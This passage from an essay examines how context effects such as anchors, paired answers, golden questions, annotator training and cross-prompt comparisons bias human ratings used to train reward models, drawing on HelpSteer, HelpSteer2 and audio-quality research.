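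Anchors do affect listeners' ratings. When Schinkel-Bielefeld varied the anchor's quality, listeners shifted their scale by up to 60% of the change, so a 10-point difference between anchors could move scores by as much as 6 points. A developer who wants comparable ratings therefore needs anchors of equal quality for every prompt.

Anchors are much harder to provide for text than for sound. A filter can turn any recording into an anchor, and no copy can be better than the original. There is no comparable way to make a reliably mediocre version of any given answer, and a model's answer may be better than the expert's. Somebody would have to write or choose the anchors for each prompt and check them. Zieliński adds that anchors work only if their flaws resemble those of the items under test, so an anchor full of clumsy sentences may not help annotators score an answer with a factual error. If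 each prompt has two model answers, adding two anchors doubles the number of answers that annotators have to read.

### Calibration examples and questions with known answers

Showing annotators marked examples before they start is cheaper. For *HelpSteer*, an early dataset of ratings from Nvidia, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave about 200 annotators a definition of every mark on each scale and some annotated examples. The annotators then took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. This should make them less dependent on the first few answers they see, which they would otherwise have to use as examples. But *HelpSteer* reports no comparison with untrained annotators, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The benefit could also fade, since annotators who have rated hundreds of answers may remember those better than the examples.

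Developers can also mix questions with known answers into the work itself. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions need clear answers and should look like the others. They suggest using a reward model to find pairs in which one answer is almost certainly better. They checked the 10% of pairs where the reward model was most certain in each of six datasets, and in most of the datasets the model agreed with human annotators on more than 90% of those pairs.

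The researchers tried this with 90 online annotators. Some got golden questions of this kind, and others got questions with an explicit instruction, such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who answered all the inserted questions correctly were also more accurate than the others on the rest of the work, and this difference was larger with the golden questions. The researchers estimate that a few dozen such questions, up to about a hundred, are enough.

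This is good evidence about who is paying attention, but an attentive annotator can still mark an answer down because the one before it was excellent. Questions with obvious answers are also a poor way to detect this effect. In Zieliński's experiment, a researcher who looked only at the best and worst versions would have concluded that the scale was stable, but its middle moved by 27 points.

A developer who wants to detect a shift should therefore insert middling answers and track their average rating, instead of counting right and wrong responses. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, a shift of 0.3 points between two rounds is statistically significant with roughly 90 ratings of the inserted answers per round. Thirty annotators could supply these by rating three inserted answers each, or 6% of a batch of 50. The inserted answers also become part of the comparison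 set, so every batch should contain the same mix of them.

### From one answer to two

HelpSteer's annotators rated each answer independently of the other answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues chose this method partly to limit cost, because the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the number of possible pairs grows much faster.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the next version of the dataset, switched to having annotators rate two answers to the same prompt, one after the other. The researchers expected this to produce better-calibrated scores, because an annotator who finds one answer much better than the other should also give it a much higher score. It should also discourage careless work and make checking easier. The advantage for comparison effects is that annotators read the second answer after a relevant one, rather than after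 whatever they happened to read before.

The table shows how well annotators agreed, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. Zero means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotations | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
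| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The rise from 0.465 to 0.706 is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of pairing. Both figures come from HelpSteer2, where annotators may have rated answers in pairs from the start. (HelpSteer had only one annotator per answer, so it has no agreement figure to compare.) Between the two figures, the developers and their vendor clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, and had at least two people review each annotation. They also collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed most, which automatically raises agreement. If five people rate an answer 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5, keeping 3, 3 and 4 reduces the largest disagreement from four points to one without anyone changing their rating. The final dataset excludes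 about half of all the annotations.

Comparing the trained reward models doesn't answer the question either. The same 70-billion-parameter language model scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, answers from stronger and more varied models, and at least three annotators per answer instead of one.

Agreement is the wrong measure for comparison effects because everyone who rated a given answer saw it with the same partner. If an impressive partner lowered every rating by a point, the annotators would agree just as much. Pairing may also spread the ratings out. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a pairwise comparison as an extreme case of narrowing the range, and the standard deviation of helpfulness ratings rose from 0.98 in HelpSteer to 1.27 in HelpSteer2, though more varied answers could easily explain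 that rise too. The developers could have tested for comparison effects by showing an answer with one partner to half of its annotators and with a different partner to the other half.

When a prompt has more than two answers, a developer could also compare each one with the same reference answer. Nine answers would then need nine comparisons, instead of the 36 needed to compare every pair, and none would be at a disadvantage from facing a stronger opponent than the others. But if all nine easily beat the reference answer, the developer would learn almost nothing about which of them is best.

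### Teaching people how to choose

The methods so far change what annotators see, whereas Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change how annotators choose (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). Training a reward model assumes a rule for how people turn their values into choices. If people don't follow that rule, the developer can look for one that fits their choices better or get them to follow the current one.

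The participants watched pairs of short clips in which a van drives around a grid. The van loses a point for each move, gains points for coins and gets 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values first, then chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers considered two rules for which clip is better. Under the partial return rule, it is the one in which the van scores more points. Under the regret rule, it is the one in which the van's decisions are closer to the best possible. A clip in which the van picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may be the better one under the partial return rule but the worse one under the regret rule.

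They tried three interventions. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. The second taught people to calculate that quantity and gave them practice pairs, 12 of them with feedback. The third only changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule with and without each intervention.

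| Intervention | Partial return rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity worked well for both rules, but it requires knowing the reward function that the developer is trying to learn. Training worked almost as well in the game people had trained on. In a new game with a spaceship and different point values, training in the regret rule had no effect, while training in the partial return rule still worked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and these participants found it harder to stay focused. Training in the regret rule also had less room to help, since untrained people already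 followed that rule 72.9% of the time.

Rewording the question takes almost no effort and raised agreement with the partial return rule by about ten percentage points, but it had no measurable effect on agreement with the regret rule. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question designed to encourage a third rule significantly shifted people towards the regret rule instead.

The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten, so one or two unusual participants could have noticeably changed the percentages. The experiments also tested choices between sequences of actions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the rules mostly coincide when people judge a single answer from a language model. None of the interventions targeted the comparison set. The results are still relevant because they show that a short course, or even one sentence,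 can change people's choices when their information about the game's rewards stays the same. An annotation team could, for example, ask "Would this answer be good enough if the user saw nothing else?" and check whether the other answer on the screen then has less effect on people's judgments.

People can learn to follow a rule without always agreeing with it. On a 7-point scale of how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people trained in partial return averaged 4.2 and people trained in regret averaged 6.3. This may not matter if annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgment, to use Coyne's distinction, but if they are meant to show what people prefer, the training has partly replaced that evidence with the designers' opinion. Better conformity to a rule also doesn't guarantee a better reward function. Training people in the partial return rule led to comparatively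 poor learned behaviour in the original game, which the researchers attribute to a separate weakness of fitting rewards with that rule.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators have to choose based on small differences, and irrelevant influences can easily change which one they choose. Sun and colleagues' proposal to compare answers to different prompts could help here.

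Their argument starts from a normal distribution. Suppose the quality of answers to one prompt varies with variance σ², and the average quality varies from prompt to prompt with variance τ². The gap between two random answers then has this variance:

same prompt: 2σ²

different prompts: 2σ² + 2τ²

Suppose also that an annotator picks the better answer with probability sigmoid(β × gap), where β is the annotator's sensitivity to differences in quality. The table starts from a case where β²σ² = 1 and uses the accuracy figures that Sun and colleagues calculate. The last column follows from the same formula, because halving β has the same effect as halving every gap.

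| Variation between prompts (τ²/σ²) | Correct choices | Loss of sensitivity that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0, or same prompt | 67.5% | – |
| 1 | 72.5% | 29% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 50% |
| 9 | 84.3% | 68% |

They also prove, more generally, that pairing across prompts never lowers the average share of correct choices for a broad class of single-peaked, symmetric distributions. The proof assumes that accuracy depends only on the size of the gap and rises more and more slowly as the gap grows.

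The benefit depends mostly on that condition on accuracy, which means that comparing a poem with tax advice is no harder than comparing two poems when the gap in quality is the same. This assumption probably doesn't merit much confidence without a test. If prompts differ as much as answers to one prompt do, the whole benefit disappears once annotators become 29% less sensitive.

In the paper's experiments, across six language models and two datasets, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt pairs picked better answers in best-of-500 than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality, and mostly vanished when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten. But the experiments can't show whether people can judge cross-prompt pairs, because the preferences came from an existing reward model, with some noise added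 to its choices. A reward model gives every answer a number whatever the prompt, so comparing answers to different prompts is no harder for it than comparing answers to the same one.

People implicitly compare answers to different prompts whenever they rate them on one scale, though the speech and translation evidence suggests that they don't do it very consistently. Asking for these comparisons directly could reduce one comparison effect but introduce another, because people might favour the more interesting question, or prefer a cheerful recipe to a correct refusal of a dangerous request.

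A pilot study could check whether the effects are small. It would use two answers to one prompt, A and B, and an answer to another prompt, C. Some annotators would compare A with C and B with C, and others would compare A with B directly. If the effects are small and A does better than B against C, A should usually win the direct comparison as well.

Annotators comparing responses to different prompts have to read two prompts instead of one, so the amount of extra reading depends on how long the prompts are. With HelpSteer2's average lengths, a cross-prompt pair has about 19% more text than a same-prompt pair. With HelpSteer's long prompts and short answers, it would have about 71% more.

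### Is a controlled context any better?

These designs may only exchange one context for another. A screen with a reference answer, two anchors and a carefully worded question is more uniform than an ordinary batch, but most chatbot users see one answer and no anchors. The answer that wins under controlled conditions may not be the one they would like best. Audio researchers have the same problem. In a separate review of rating biases, Zieliński concludes that methods of assessing sound quality are "inherently relative". In his MUSHRA paper, he goes further and doubts whether sound quality has a true value that a test could find. He says the recommendations for reducing bias mostly aim to make results repeatable.

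Repeatability is still useful because the developer can compare scores between rounds of feedback if every round uses the same context. That was impossible in the example where the average rating fell while quality rose. But the objection is partly right, because a consistent context can consistently favour the wrong answers.

A better reply is that a reward model is used to choose among several possible answers, and the user benefits from a good choice without seeing the alternatives. A side-by-side comparison is probably the better guide for facts and omissions, such as the missing alcohol warning in the earlier medicine example. The objection is stronger for length, tone and formatting, where the user's reaction to the single answer is most of what matters.

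The user's natural context is also hard to identify. Users remember earlier answers and other chatbots, and the voters on Chatbot Arena became stricter as they gained experience. Showing annotators one answer at a time therefore doesn't reproduce a user's situation either, especially if the annotators have just read forty others.

The closest approximation is a monadic test, in which each person judges only one item. Zieliński cites evidence from speech research that this can reduce some of the effects of the surrounding items, but warns that it is expensive and may be less sensitive to differences in quality. Collecting 20 ratings for each of 100 answers this way takes 2,000 people, while an ordinary design could use 20 people who each rate every answer.

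That rules it out as a way to collect training data, but not as an occasional check. A developer could have ordinary users rate a sample of answers this way, then see whether different kinds of answer rank in the same order as in the main data. If long answers win side by side but do no better than short ones when seen alone, the developer has found a specific bias in the controlled setting and can decide whether users would want it corrected.
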